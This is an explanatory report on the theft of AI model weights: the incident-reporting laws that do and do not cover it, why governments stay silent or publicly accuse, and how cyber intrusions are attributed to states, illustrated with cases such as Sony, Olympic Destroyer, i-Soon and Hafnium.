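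All fifty states have data breach laws, but these protect personal information, such as names combined with Social Security numbers. They do not cover model weights, however valuable.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both deal with frontier AI and mention the theft of weights, but neither requires developers to report every theft. Under SB 53, developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Copying weights counts only if it "results in death, bodily injury" or similar harm, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same condition, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI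 Developers* (2026) compares the reporting deadlines, which are 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, but neither deadline applies when weights are copied without causing such harm.

Another part of these laws covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but in California, copying a model from a server does not by itself fall under it. The harm covered there includes the loss of more than a billion dollars' worth of property, and frontier weights could be worth more than that. But the loss must come from certain things the model does, such as acting without human oversight in a way that would be theft if a person did it (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). If the thief later used the model and somebody got hurt, a duty to report might arise then, perhaps years after the break-in, and the developer would still have to connect the injury to the stolen copy.

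New York's original text was stricter. The version the governor signed in December 2025 counted theft of weights and unauthorised access to them as safety incidents, according to National Law Review. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives the test as "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", with no need for an actual injury. A developer that lost its weights to a foreign spy service would have had trouble denying such a risk, though it could have argued that an intelligence agency wasn't planning mass casualties. An amendment in 2026 brought the law closer to California's and added the injury condition, according to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that unauthorised copying of weights out of a company's systems should count as a critical safety incident by itself, which would cover thefts that injure no one.

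The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, such as exfiltration of weights, to the European Commission's AI Office within five days of learning of them. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. The AI Office has to keep confidential information secret, so it could know about a theft in San Francisco that neither the public nor any Californian agency had heard of. For developers that did not sign, the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident depends on harm, such as death or serious damage to property, and it's debatable whether copying damages property when the owner still has the original.

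The last rule comes from a 2022 US law on critical infrastructure, which requires CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to write reporting requirements. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover most large companies in sectors that include information technology. They would have 72 hours to report a substantial loss of confidentiality, which fits stolen model weights well. This duty begins only when a final rule takes effect. The law exempts the reports from freedom of information requests, and the public gets anonymous summaries.

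### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must describe its risks, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. Anthropic filed its registration statement in October 2026. According to *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), Anthropic described model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. The article picks out seven China-related disclosures, none of which is a state break-in at Anthropic itself. The state hacking that Anthropic mentioned had other victims. Anthropic said it had determined with high confidence that a Chinese state-supported group manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, in attempts to breach about 30 organisations in 2025, a few of which succeeded.

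Companies have sometimes described intrusions as hypothetical risks after they had happened. In 2024, the SEC fined four technology companies for misleading investors about breaches connected to the SolarWinds campaign, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence. One of them, Unisys, paid $4 million for calling such risks hypothetical when it knew that intruders had taken gigabytes of its data. That penalty was small for a large company, but Anthropic would have far more to lose from investors' lawsuits if it had hidden a serious theft during its IPO. The absence of a reported break-in is therefore some evidence that Anthropic knew of no major state theft when it filed.

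It is much weaker evidence about thefts that Anthropic had not noticed. In April 2026, an outside tip led the company to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to use its models without permission, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had been open for several weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took model weights or customer data. Anthropic described the incident in a risk report that August.

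## Why governments stay silent or name a culprit

An intelligence agency may know about a theft the victim never noticed, because it reads the thief's messages or has an agent in the ministry that received the files. Officials often keep that knowledge secret even when the evidence is good.

### What an accusation can give away

Governments classify information when its release could harm national security. Agencies are especially protective of "sources and methods", meaning the agents, intercepts and hacked computers that supply their information. Suppose an American agent inside a foreign intelligence service passes on a memo ordering the theft of a model's weights. If US officials quote the memo, the service will look for the leak among the people who received it. Even if officials don't quote it, thieves who left no traces on the victim's network can infer from a confident accusation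 that somebody on their own side talked.

A public accusation can expose the source behind it, so officials have to weigh the value of the accusation against everything the source might still provide. If an agent would reveal ten more thefts, and an accusation has a 50 percent chance of exposing the agent, making it would lose five future warnings on average. Agencies lose more when they expose better sources, so thin published evidence doesn't show that an agency has nothing better.

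The loss is not inevitable. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, point out that an agency can sometimes learn more by watching a surprised adversary clean up. It can also publish the techniques it finds hardest to observe, hoping the hackers will switch to ones it sees more easily. Somebody else may also publish first. Canada's signals intelligence agency and the Russian security firm Kaspersky, for example, both tracked the same French spying operation. Once a firm has released its findings, a government can cite them without revealing its own source.

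Governments lose almost nothing by revealing some cases. In April 2018, Dutch officers caught four members of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, in a car full of hacking equipment outside the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. Six months later, the Dutch government published their passports, photographs of the equipment and a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to the airport. Egloff and Smeets judge that the Dutch and British services lost little or no intelligence by doing so. They note that a similar display would have been much harder if the Dutch had learned of the plan by hacking the GRU.

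### Other reasons to say nothing

An agency that is watching an intruder may want to see what the intruder takes next and where the files go. A public accusation would end that monitoring early. A government can also complain to the other state in private, which may be a serious diplomatic step but adds nothing to the public record.

Trade can also affect how a government responds. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Washington had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over a vast telecoms spying campaign because it did not want to derail a trade truce. Malay Mail carried Reuters' account of the story in *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025). Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) said that punishing Chinese hackers was a lower priority than managing trade with Beijing. In this case, though, the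 truce did not stop US agencies from accusing China. They had already blamed it for the campaign, and they kept naming Chinese hackers afterwards, including in an October 2026 advisory that the NSA issued with the FBI about "Chinese Government-linked" intruders (NSA, 2026).

Victims may also ask for silence. An AI company that calls the FBI about a stolen training method will usually want its name kept out of the news. If officials expose it anyway, other companies may not report thefts of their own.

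Finally, a government that spies may prefer not to start an argument about spying. Egloff and Smeets note that even allies routinely hack each other, and that international law largely does not address peacetime espionage. The US government has long distinguished spying for national security, which it does, from stealing secrets to help companies, which it says it does not do. Stealing a frontier model can serve either purpose. If China's army copied American weights to study their military uses, US officials who wanted the same information about Chinese models would find it awkward to object. They would have a stronger case if the weights went to a Chinese company, but then they would have to show who received them.

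### Why governments name culprits

The most common argument for naming a culprit is deterrence. A state that expects exposure, or the sanctions that may follow, might leave the target alone. Accusations can also support norms, the informal rules about what states may do to each other's computers. Egloff and Smeets think espionage is a poor place to start building norms, because nearly every state spies. A norm against stealing industrial secrets is a better starting point for governments willing to give up the practice themselves.

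A more practical reason to name a culprit is to warn defenders. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, explained that network administrators have more flaws than they have time to fix, and that they fix one faster when they hear a foreign intelligence service is using it. Publishing technical details also hinders the hackers, who may have to replace tools and servers. They lose the most if the tools were secret and expensive, and very little if they used free software or an employee's own password.

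Officials also have domestic reasons to name a culprit, since a well-publicised case can help an agency defend its budget or its territory against rival agencies. Egloff and Smeets assume in their framework that governments do not deliberately blame the wrong state, but an agency can still distort the record by publishing only the true cases that suit it. Florian Egloff argues in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* (2020) that public attributions give a skewed picture of cyber conflict, partly because of political, commercial and legal constraints.

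### Whether naming changes behaviour

There is little direct evidence of how public disclosure affects hacking groups. Egloff and Smeets cite a 2020 Columbia University study as one of the few attempts to measure this. The researchers examined nine groups before and after public disclosures. They concluded that the disclosures had "unequivocally failed" to deter similar behaviour, though pauses in the groups' activity suggested that they had succeeded in creating friction.

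A pause in a group's visible activity is ambiguous, because the group may have stopped work or switched to tools nobody recognises. Some apparent disruption may therefore be a loss of visibility, which would make the next theft harder to detect.

The best case for a larger effect is the September 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The US had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, and Egloff and Smeets credit the charges with speeding up the talks. In 2016, the security firm FireEye reported that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But the fall began about a year before the agreement, while Xi was reorganising the army, and FireEye thought the remaining hackers had become stealthier. The charges may have helped, though nobody can say by how much. By 2018,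 US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

### Sony, 2014

In November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped computers at Sony Pictures and published employees' emails. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. Less than a month later, the FBI blamed the North Korean government. It said the malware resembled code that North Korean hackers had used before and contained internet addresses linked to the country. It also saw similarities to a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. The FBI added that it couldn't share everything it knew because it needed to protect its sources and methods.

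Several security researchers were unconvinced. Hackers copy each other's code and work through other people's computers, so an imitator could have left the published clues. One firm, Norse, promoted the theory that a former Sony employee was to blame. In January 2015, the FBI's director, James Comey, answered that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their location and had connected from addresses that only North Koreans used. This was much better evidence, but the FBI did not release the logs of those connections.

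Later that month, the New York Times reported that the NSA had broken into North Korean networks years earlier, and that what it saw there had helped persuade Obama. If so, the sceptics had been disputing the weakest part of the case. The report also shows how a disputed accusation can lead to the exposure of intelligence methods, since within weeks North Korea could read in a newspaper roughly how the Americans knew. In 2018, US prosecutors published a far more detailed account in a criminal complaint against a North Korean programmer.

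### Salt Typhoon, 2025

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for hackers who broke into telecoms companies in the US and many other countries. In August 2025, 23 agencies from 13 countries issued a joint advisory, NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which traced the activity back to at least 2021. The agencies published far more technical evidence than the FBI had in the Sony case, including internet addresses, rules for detecting the hackers' software and the flaws the hackers had exploited. They also described small habits, such as a preference for naming an access list "20". A telecoms engineer could use this evidence to search for the same intruders.

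The agencies linked the hacking to three named Chinese companies, which they said sold cyber products and services to China's intelligence services, including units of the army and the Ministry of State Security. They published no contract, payment or message to support this, so readers had to take their word that the companies were involved and that they supplied the intelligence services. Even if both claims are true, the intelligence services did not necessarily order any particular break-in. The best public argument that the state directed the hacking is the choice of target, since records of who calls whom are more useful to a spy agency than to a software company.

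The number of signatories is weaker corroboration than it seems if some of them relied on American intelligence. CISA (2025) said the advisory drew on investigations in several countries, so at least some of the evidence was probably independent. Security firms had also tracked overlapping activity under their own names for it. The agencies warned that those names might not match their grouping exactly, and admitted that how the hackers first got in remained a "critical information gap".

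### China's accusation against the NSA

In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates Beijing Time. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025), the ministry said the NSA had stolen data from employees' phones in 2022 through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service, and had later used 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" on the center's networks. The ministry did not name the brand.

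China's national computer emergency team published technical details. Efficient Ops's *NSA‑Backed Attack on China's Time‑keeping Center* lists the names of several malicious programs, the internet addresses that controlled them and the dates the attackers installed them. One program is called New_Dsz_Implant, apparently after DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking toolkit that leaked in 2017. A resemblance to DanderSpritz would be weak evidence by itself, because anyone could have copied the toolkit after the leak. As with Salt Typhoon, outsiders got a good description of the intrusion but had to take the link to a government largely on trust. The Chinese accusation also had no foreign co-signatories.

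State media went further than the ministry. Cui (2025) reported a warning that the attack could have disrupted power, finance and even space launches, but the headline, *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*, presented this possible damage as a plot.

Beijing has since used the case to answer American accusations. On 26 August 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized internet domains from two hacking platforms. It said they were run by a Chinese firm whose clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and military, according to CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026). The next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the statement "lacks evidence" and brought up the time centre, according to Feng's *China rejects US cyber smear* (2026). The day after that, the department revised its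 statement to clarify that the prominent organisations it had named were targets, according to The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over ‘state-sponsored’ charges* (2026). The revision did not change who was accused, but anyone who had counted break-ins from the first version would have counted too many.

Feng's article in the state-run Global Times also contains a rare claim of AI espionage against China. An unnamed expert said that NightEagle, a hacking group "originating from the US", had targeted Chinese AI and large-model companies, among others, and had stolen one victim's emails for nearly a year. The expert named no victim and gave no evidence of a link to a US agency. The claim deserves about as much weight as an anonymous American official's remark about an unnamed Chinese group.

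China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, was more careful in September 2026. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure but did not allege that anyone had used them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Such a warning requires no secret evidence because it concerns only what the models can do.

### A congressional report with a classified annex

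In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies that use Chinese AI models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. The contents page lists a classified annex.

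Much of the report does not depend on secrets. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes findings that came from the companies themselves, such as DoorDash's statement that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. The companies had no obvious reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese models.

The claim about theft has much less public support. In the foreword, the chairmen wrote that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, and in the next sentence that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The public source for the harvesting is the September distillation advisory, which alleged only that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. The chairmen may have seen proof of a closer connection in their briefings. The classified annex may equally deal with something else,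 such as the AI company Zhipu's alleged ties to the Chinese military, which one of the public annexes covers. The chairmen have some reason to be careful, because members of Congress who have read the classified annex could object if it contradicted the public text, although those members could not explain their objection in public. Until someone declassifies the annex, its existence is not evidence that a government directed any theft.

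### Which AI thefts governments are likely to reveal

Governments are most likely to publicise AI espionage when the evidence comes from a source they don't need to protect, such as a company's server logs or an engineer's laptop. They also have reason to speak when the same hackers are attacking many companies, because defenders need the technical details. And they risk less by making an accusation that a company has already made, as Anthropic had before the distillation advisory.

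Governments are least likely to reveal a quiet theft from a single company that they know about only through an agent or an intercept. The theft of a model's weights could easily be such a case. There may be no other victims to warn, the company may want silence, and the government may want to protect a source that might also report on what the thieves do with the model. Governments are also unlikely to disclose thefts by allies. A major theft would be hard to keep secret forever, since dozens of officials might know about it and some would see political value in a leak, especially if they wanted tighter export controls. But a leak may come years later and without supporting documents.

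Evidence that a state directed the hacking is often the most secret part of a case, because orders pass between officials and leave nothing on the victim's computers. Public accusations therefore tend to be more convincing about what the hackers did than about who sent them. If officials haven't disclosed a broad hacking campaign against AI companies, that is reasonable evidence that they don't know of one. Their silence about the theft of a single model is much weaker evidence, because they might have kept quiet even if they knew of one.

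## From a hacked machine to a government: how intrusions are attributed

Investigators seldom find a government's orders on a hacked computer, so they start from the traces left there and reason back towards whoever sent the hackers. This takes four inferences. The first links the traces to an activity cluster, a set of intrusions that share tools, servers or habits. The others link the cluster to people, those people to an organisation, and the organisation to a state's orders.

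Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, warn that uncertainty tends to grow as analysts move from the hacked machine to the government behind the intrusion. Logs may show how an intruder got in, but not why a government wanted the files. If an attribution depends on four inferences, and analysts have a 90 percent chance of getting each one right provided the earlier ones were right, they will get all four right only about 66 percent of the time.

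Evidence from outside the victim's network can help link an intrusion to a government in fewer steps. In 1998, US investigators discovered Moonlight Maze, a long series of intrusions into the Defense Department, NASA and universities. The FBI struggled with the case until a military task force contributed intercepts, human sources and old overhead photographs. The task force searched the photographs for signs of new communications equipment on suspect buildings. The investigators eventually blamed the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that states with capable intelligence agencies can attribute skilled operations better than even the best private firms.

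### From traces to a cluster

An investigation often begins with a suspicious internet address, or with a file whose hash matches that of known malware. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it stays the same unless the file changes. Analysts also look for the attackers' habits, such as sending junior staff a certain kind of email and then moving through the network with the same tool. When enough of these signs recur in a second intrusion, analysts group the two intrusions into one cluster.

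A feature shared by two intrusions is weaker evidence of a common source if many people could have produced it. The malware Duqu contained pieces of Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Its makers had apparently worked from Stuxnet's source code, which was not in general circulation, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. But FireEye described "digital quartermasters" that supply the same software to several hacking groups. When that happens, investigators can use the software to identify the supplier but not the group that used it. Servers also vary in how much they reveal about the hackers. A rented server may come with billing records, and one the hackers own may reveal where they are, but a hijacked computer leads first to an owner who had no part in the intrusion.

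Suppose, hypothetically, that a tool appears in 80 percent of group A's intrusions and 40 percent of group B's. Finding it doubles the odds that the intruder was A rather than B. But if B attacks AI companies three times as often as A does, B is still more likely to be responsible. A third group that wants to be mistaken for A will plant the tool every time, so finding it slightly raises the odds that the intruder was this impostor rather than A.

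Analysts also disagree about where a cluster ends. Rid and Buchanan note that one firm may see a single large campaign where another sees several small ones. In 2011, hackers broke into the security firm RSA and compromised its login tokens. Intruders reportedly later used that access to get into the defence company Lockheed Martin. An analyst who examined only one of these break-ins could easily have missed the connection.

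### From a cluster to people

According to *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, the most advanced states no longer have difficulty identifying the machines behind an intrusion, but identifying the people, organisations or states responsible is still hard.

Working hours and language can narrow the list of suspects. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers in 2014, they noted that the hackers' servers kept Shanghai business hours and went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. But Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia share China's time zone, so even genuine hours cannot identify a single country, and hackers can fake them with a timer. Language is a little more specific. The Careto malware's developers used Spanish computer settings and Spanish slang that a foreigner would be unlikely to know. Rid and Buchanan think language is also easy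 to fake, at least for a sophisticated group.

Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing public evidence generally came from perpetrators' mistakes. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had also used in a request for technical help. The request led to an email address containing his real name. A leader of the hacking collective Anonymous once forgot to switch on the software that hid his internet address. Relying on such mistakes adds to the selection bias towards careless hackers.

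When an account points to a named person, the main alternative explanation is that somebody else was using it. Analysts test this by looking for independent evidence that identifies the same person. If a nickname, a server registration and a payment all lead back to one email address, they count as little more than one piece of evidence, because someone who stole the email account could have produced all three.

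### From people to an organisation

In 2014, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike traced "cpyy", a nickname found in a series of intrusions, to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder named "office", with pictures of military hats, equipment and buildings. The researcher matched the buildings to the Shanghai headquarters of Unit 61486 of the Chinese army. Rid and Buchanan find this evidence convincing, though they report that FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into hackers' online identities.

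Even a correct match between a person and an employer does not show that the employer was behind the intrusion. The hacker may have left the job beforehand, or may have carried out the intrusion at night for private profit. Investigators therefore need the dates of the employment and the intrusion, and some sign that the employer supplied the tools, the target or the pay.

An attack's targets can help identify the attacker. The spying program Ouroboros searched victims' computers for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which would interest few criminals. The resources an attack required can also narrow the list of suspects. Stuxnet's makers needed Iranian-type centrifuges to test it, which ruled out private groups and most governments. Neither clue would help much with a stolen AI model, because an army and a start-up could both use the weights, and a thief with an engineer's password needs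 no rare equipment.

### The false clues in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It wiped files, knocked the Games' website offline and stopped spectators from printing their tickets. Talos, the research arm of the technology company Cisco, examined the malware, which it called Olympic Destroyer, and found clues pointing to several possible attackers.

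- The malware looked for a file whose name resembled one used by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Like a Lazarus program, it wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. Both details were already public, so anyone could have copied them.
- The security firm Intezer found that 18.5 percent of the code matched a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a group that researchers associate with China. But the tool came from Mimikatz, a program anyone can download.
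- Intezer also found a function for generating encryption keys that it had seen only in the malware of APT10, another group linked to China.
- The malware stole passwords and spread through networks in much the same way as NotPetya, which had caused enormous damage in 2017.

Talos concluded that the malware alone could not identify the culprit.

The best clue linking Olympic Destroyer to Lazarus was forged. Programs built with Microsoft's standard tools contain a hidden block of data, called the Rich header, that lists the tools and versions used to make them. Olympic Destroyer's wiping component had exactly the same Rich header as an older Lazarus program. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, the header listed Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from 1998, but the wiping component referred to a part of Windows that did not exist then and contained start-up code that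 only the 2010 version of the tools produces. When Kaspersky's analysts built nearly identical code with the 2010 tools, they got a completely different header, so the hackers must have copied theirs from the Lazarus program.

A second copy of the malware supported this. Somebody in France uploaded it to a malware-scanning service a few hours after the attack. Its header looked genuine, and it lacked the first version's 60-minute delay before shutdown. Kaspersky's analysts thought the hackers had built it in a hurry and forgotten to add the fake header. They relied partly on the file's creation time, which a hacker can also fake, but the proof that the first version's header was copied does not depend on that time.

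Kaspersky had reasons to recheck the malware's match to Lazarus, even though it looked almost perfect. Its researchers had inspected an affected site in South Korea, and Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* explains that the apparent motive and other details did not fit Lazarus. A team with only the malware would have had less reason to doubt the match.

In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 of Russia's GRU. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) lists what each officer allegedly did, including two who allegedly wrote parts of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. If the charges are right, Talos had a clue to the real culprit within weeks of the attack. But that clue appeared no stronger than the ones pointing to Lazarus or APT10, and Talos had no sound reason to prefer it.

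SecureWorld reported that US officials said the attempt to frame North Korea had failed. However, researchers can only study false flags that failed, because a successful one would appear in the record as a correct attribution. Edwards (2017) notes that it is hard to disguise an attack completely and equally hard to guarantee where digital evidence came from.

### From an organisation to a state's orders

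Even when investigators know who hacked a company and where the hackers worked, they may not know what role a government played. Jason Healey's scale of state responsibility, which Lin adapted, has ten grades. For each grade, the table applies the rules of international law that GCSP's Chinese and European lawyers describe.

| Healey's grade | What the government does | Does the hacking count as the state's own act? |
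|---|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the hackers | No |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Tries to stop them but can't | No |
| State-ignored | Knows and does nothing | No |
| State-encouraged | Urges them on as a matter of policy | No |
| State-shaped | Gives them some support | Not for support alone |
| State-coordinated | Suggests details of the operation | Depends on how much it controls |
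| State-ordered | Tells private hackers to attack | Yes, within the limits of the order |
| State-rogue-conducted | Has lost control of its own staff | Yes, if they act in an official capacity |
| State-executed | Uses its own staff | Yes |
| State-integrated | Combines its staff with private hackers | Yes for its staff, and for the others if it instructs or controls them |

When private hackers have no clear instructions from a state, most courts and scholars use the "effective control" test, which the International Court of Justice set out in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The state must control the particular operation from start to finish and be able to stop it. Giving the hackers money, tools, encouragement and a safe place to live is not enough. GCSP's lawyers illustrate effective control with a government that secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a popular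 program, oversees the work and makes sure the program reaches its targets.

A looser test, "overall control", comes from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It requires that a government support a group and help organise or plan its activities. Some scholars think it suits hacking better, because a government can easily stay just short of effective control and still get what it wants. But the tribunal designed it for organised armed groups, and many hackers are too loosely organised to qualify. GCSP's lawyers consider it premature to treat overall control as the law for cyber operations.

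"State-sponsored" has no fixed place on Healey's scale. *Cyber Red Flags*, from the think tank interface, defines a similar term, "state-backed", as everything from "state-encouraged" to "state-integrated", which is seven of the ten grades. That range covers both a private hacker whom officials encouraged and an army officer following orders, although under international law only the officer's hacking is the state's own act. State direction begins further up the scale, at "state-ordered".

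Healey (2012) included the lower grades in *Beyond Attribution* because he thought analysts wasted effort identifying attacking machines when policymakers mainly needed to know which government to blame, and because he wanted nations to answer for major attacks from their territory or by their citizens. This makes sense for a diplomat who wants another government to act against hackers it has been ignoring. It works badly for counting espionage, because it would count a theft by a private Chinese or Russian gang against the state without any evidence that an official knew about it.

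Analysts may also blame a government because they expect it to be responsible. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who find that a few local Shia activists attacked the state oil company. The investigators might assume that Iran gave the orders, even without evidence of a link. An American analyst who finds a Chinese engineer behind a theft of model weights could make the same mistake. To test the assumption, the analyst should ask what a purely private theft would have looked like and look for evidence that doesn't fit, such as an officer's message sent before the break-in.

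### i-Soon: hacking to order and on speculation

In February 2024, somebody anonymously published hundreds of files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. Hotham and Teng (2024) reported that the files included chat logs, sales presentations, apparent lists of British and Thai government departments, and an employee's argument with a supervisor about pay. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* initially left open whether the files were authentic, but Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) reported that experts who had reviewed them believed they were.

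The leak showed how poorly the clusters that researchers track can match real organisations. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* (2024) connected the company to RedAlpha, RedHotel and POISON CARP, three groups that researchers had tracked under separate names. According to CRN's *Leak Reveals ‘First-Of-Its-Kind’ Look At Hackers For Hire In China*, SentinelOne's researchers saw the files as a chance to reconsider some past attributions.

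A year later, US prosecutors announced charges against eight people who had worked for i-Soon and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* alleges that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the police ministry and the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence agency. The company allegedly charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes an agency asked for the hack, and at other times i-Soon hacked first and then tried to sell what it had taken.

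In their introduction, the prosecutors say that i-Soon hacked "at the direction of, and in close coordination with" the two ministries, but their individual allegations are more varied.

| Target and date | What prosecutors alleged | Grade on Healey's scale |
|---|---|---|
| New York newspaper critical of the Communist Party, 2016 | A police officer directed an attack that shut down its website | State-ordered |
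| Defense Intelligence Agency, 2017 | i-Soon sent fake login links to over 100 staff accounts, without success | Unclear, as they mention no order |
| Commerce Department, 2018 | A former i-Soon employee sent similar emails, without success | Unclear, as they mention no order |
| A second New York newspaper, 2018 | i-Soon and the police ministry broke into an employee's email, using i-Soon's software | State-integrated |
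| American religious organisation, 2022–23 | i-Soon broke in and offered the inboxes for sale, and at least one agency then gave directions | Began without a known order, then state-ordered |

An analyst with only the technical traces could have got several of these wrong. The former employee's emails in 2018 used the same trick as i-Soon's emails to the Defense Intelligence Agency, so an analyst could have put both in one cluster and blamed the company. For the second newspaper, an analyst would have traced the software to the contractor, although the police were using it themselves. For the religious organisation, an investigator who found the agency's later directions could have concluded that the agency had also ordered the break-in.

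Hacking on speculation, in which a contractor steals data first and looks for a buyer afterwards, is the hardest to classify. Under the strict legal test, a government that buys the data after the theft did not direct it. But SentinelOne's researchers concluded from the files that government requirements drive a competitive market of hackers for hire. A contractor that knows what 43 bureaus like to buy may not need an order to go and steal it. "State-encouraged" seems a fair description of such thefts, or "state-shaped" if the agency also supplies money or access in advance.

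Prosecutors announced charges against two other Chinese hackers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, on the same day as the i-Soon charges. They said that only some of the buyers of the stolen data had ties to the Chinese government or military, and that Zhou had used i-Soon to sell some of the data Yin stole. Stolen AI research could reach a ministry through a broker in the same way, without the thief knowing who the final customer was.

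### APT41 and the Yahoo hackers: spies and criminals together

Security firms use the name APT41 for Chinese hackers who spied on governments and companies and also stole from video game companies. FireEye reported in 2019 that the hackers spied at times close to Chinese office hours and attacked game companies much later at night. Their attacks for profit used malware that other groups usually keep for espionage. The time of day was therefore a slightly better guide to the purpose of an intrusion than the malware, which was a poor one.

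In 2020, US prosecutors charged three men from a company called Chengdu 404 with intrusions at more than 100 organisations. One of them, Jiang Lizhi, had allegedly told an associate that his closeness to the Ministry of State Security would protect him "unless something very big happens". Unless he was boasting, this is good evidence that the ministry tolerated him, but not that it ordered any particular theft. In 2022, the US Secret Service attributed the theft of at least $20 million in American pandemic relief to APT41, but outsiders still could not tell whether the hackers had stolen it for the state or for themselves.

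Prosecutors described a closer relationship in the Yahoo case. In 2017, they accused two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, of directing and paying criminals who had stolen data on at least 500 million Yahoo accounts in 2014. One of the criminals, Alexsey Belan, was already wanted in the US. The officers wanted access to the accounts of journalists, officials and business people. Belan allegedly also used his access to search emails for credit card and gift card numbers. Acts by private hackers that fall outside a state's instructions don't count as the state's own, so a single break-in can be partly state espionage and partly ordinary crime.

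The officers also paid Karim Baratov, a hacker living in Canada, to break into accounts at other email providers. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years in prison, but his lawyers said he had not known he was working for the FSB. So even a hired hacker who confesses fully may be unable to say which government, if any, paid him. The Kremlin denied any official involvement. The officers could have been acting for themselves, although the choice of targets makes that less likely.

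### Hafnium: an alleged order with a date

In March 2021, Microsoft revealed that hackers it called Hafnium were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Microsoft described the group as state-sponsored and operating from China. At least ten hacking groups soon attacked Exchange servers through the same flaws, so a company that found signs of such a break-in could not assume Hafnium was responsible.

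The later criminal case has more evidence than most that a government ordered an intrusion. In July 2025, US prosecutors published charges against Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu, who allegedly worked for two Shanghai companies on behalf of the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security. The prosecutors linked both men to the Hafnium campaign. They also alleged that in February 2020 Xu told a bureau officer that he had broken into a Texas university, and that the officer then directed him to the mailboxes of particular scientists working on COVID-19. If their messages are genuine, they show that the state directed Xu to those mailboxes, but not that it directed Hafnium's attack on every Exchange server a year later.

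Italian police arrested Xu in Milan that month at the request of the US. Most Chinese hackers charged in the US remain in China, so no American court can test the evidence against them. Xu's lawyer said the police had the wrong man, since Xu is a common surname and someone had stolen his phone in 2020. This defence challenged the inference linking a cluster of hacking activity to a particular person, and the rest of the case against Xu depends on that inference.

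### Shared relays and AI agents

Many hackers now route their traffic through networks of rented servers and hijacked home routers. The security firm Mandiant warned in 2024 that several Chinese groups could share one such network, and that an address might stay in it for as little as 31 days. An investigator who finds the same address in two intrusions may therefore have found two different groups that use the same supplier. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that one of the two hacking platforms the US seized in August 2026 was a relay called QTRouter.

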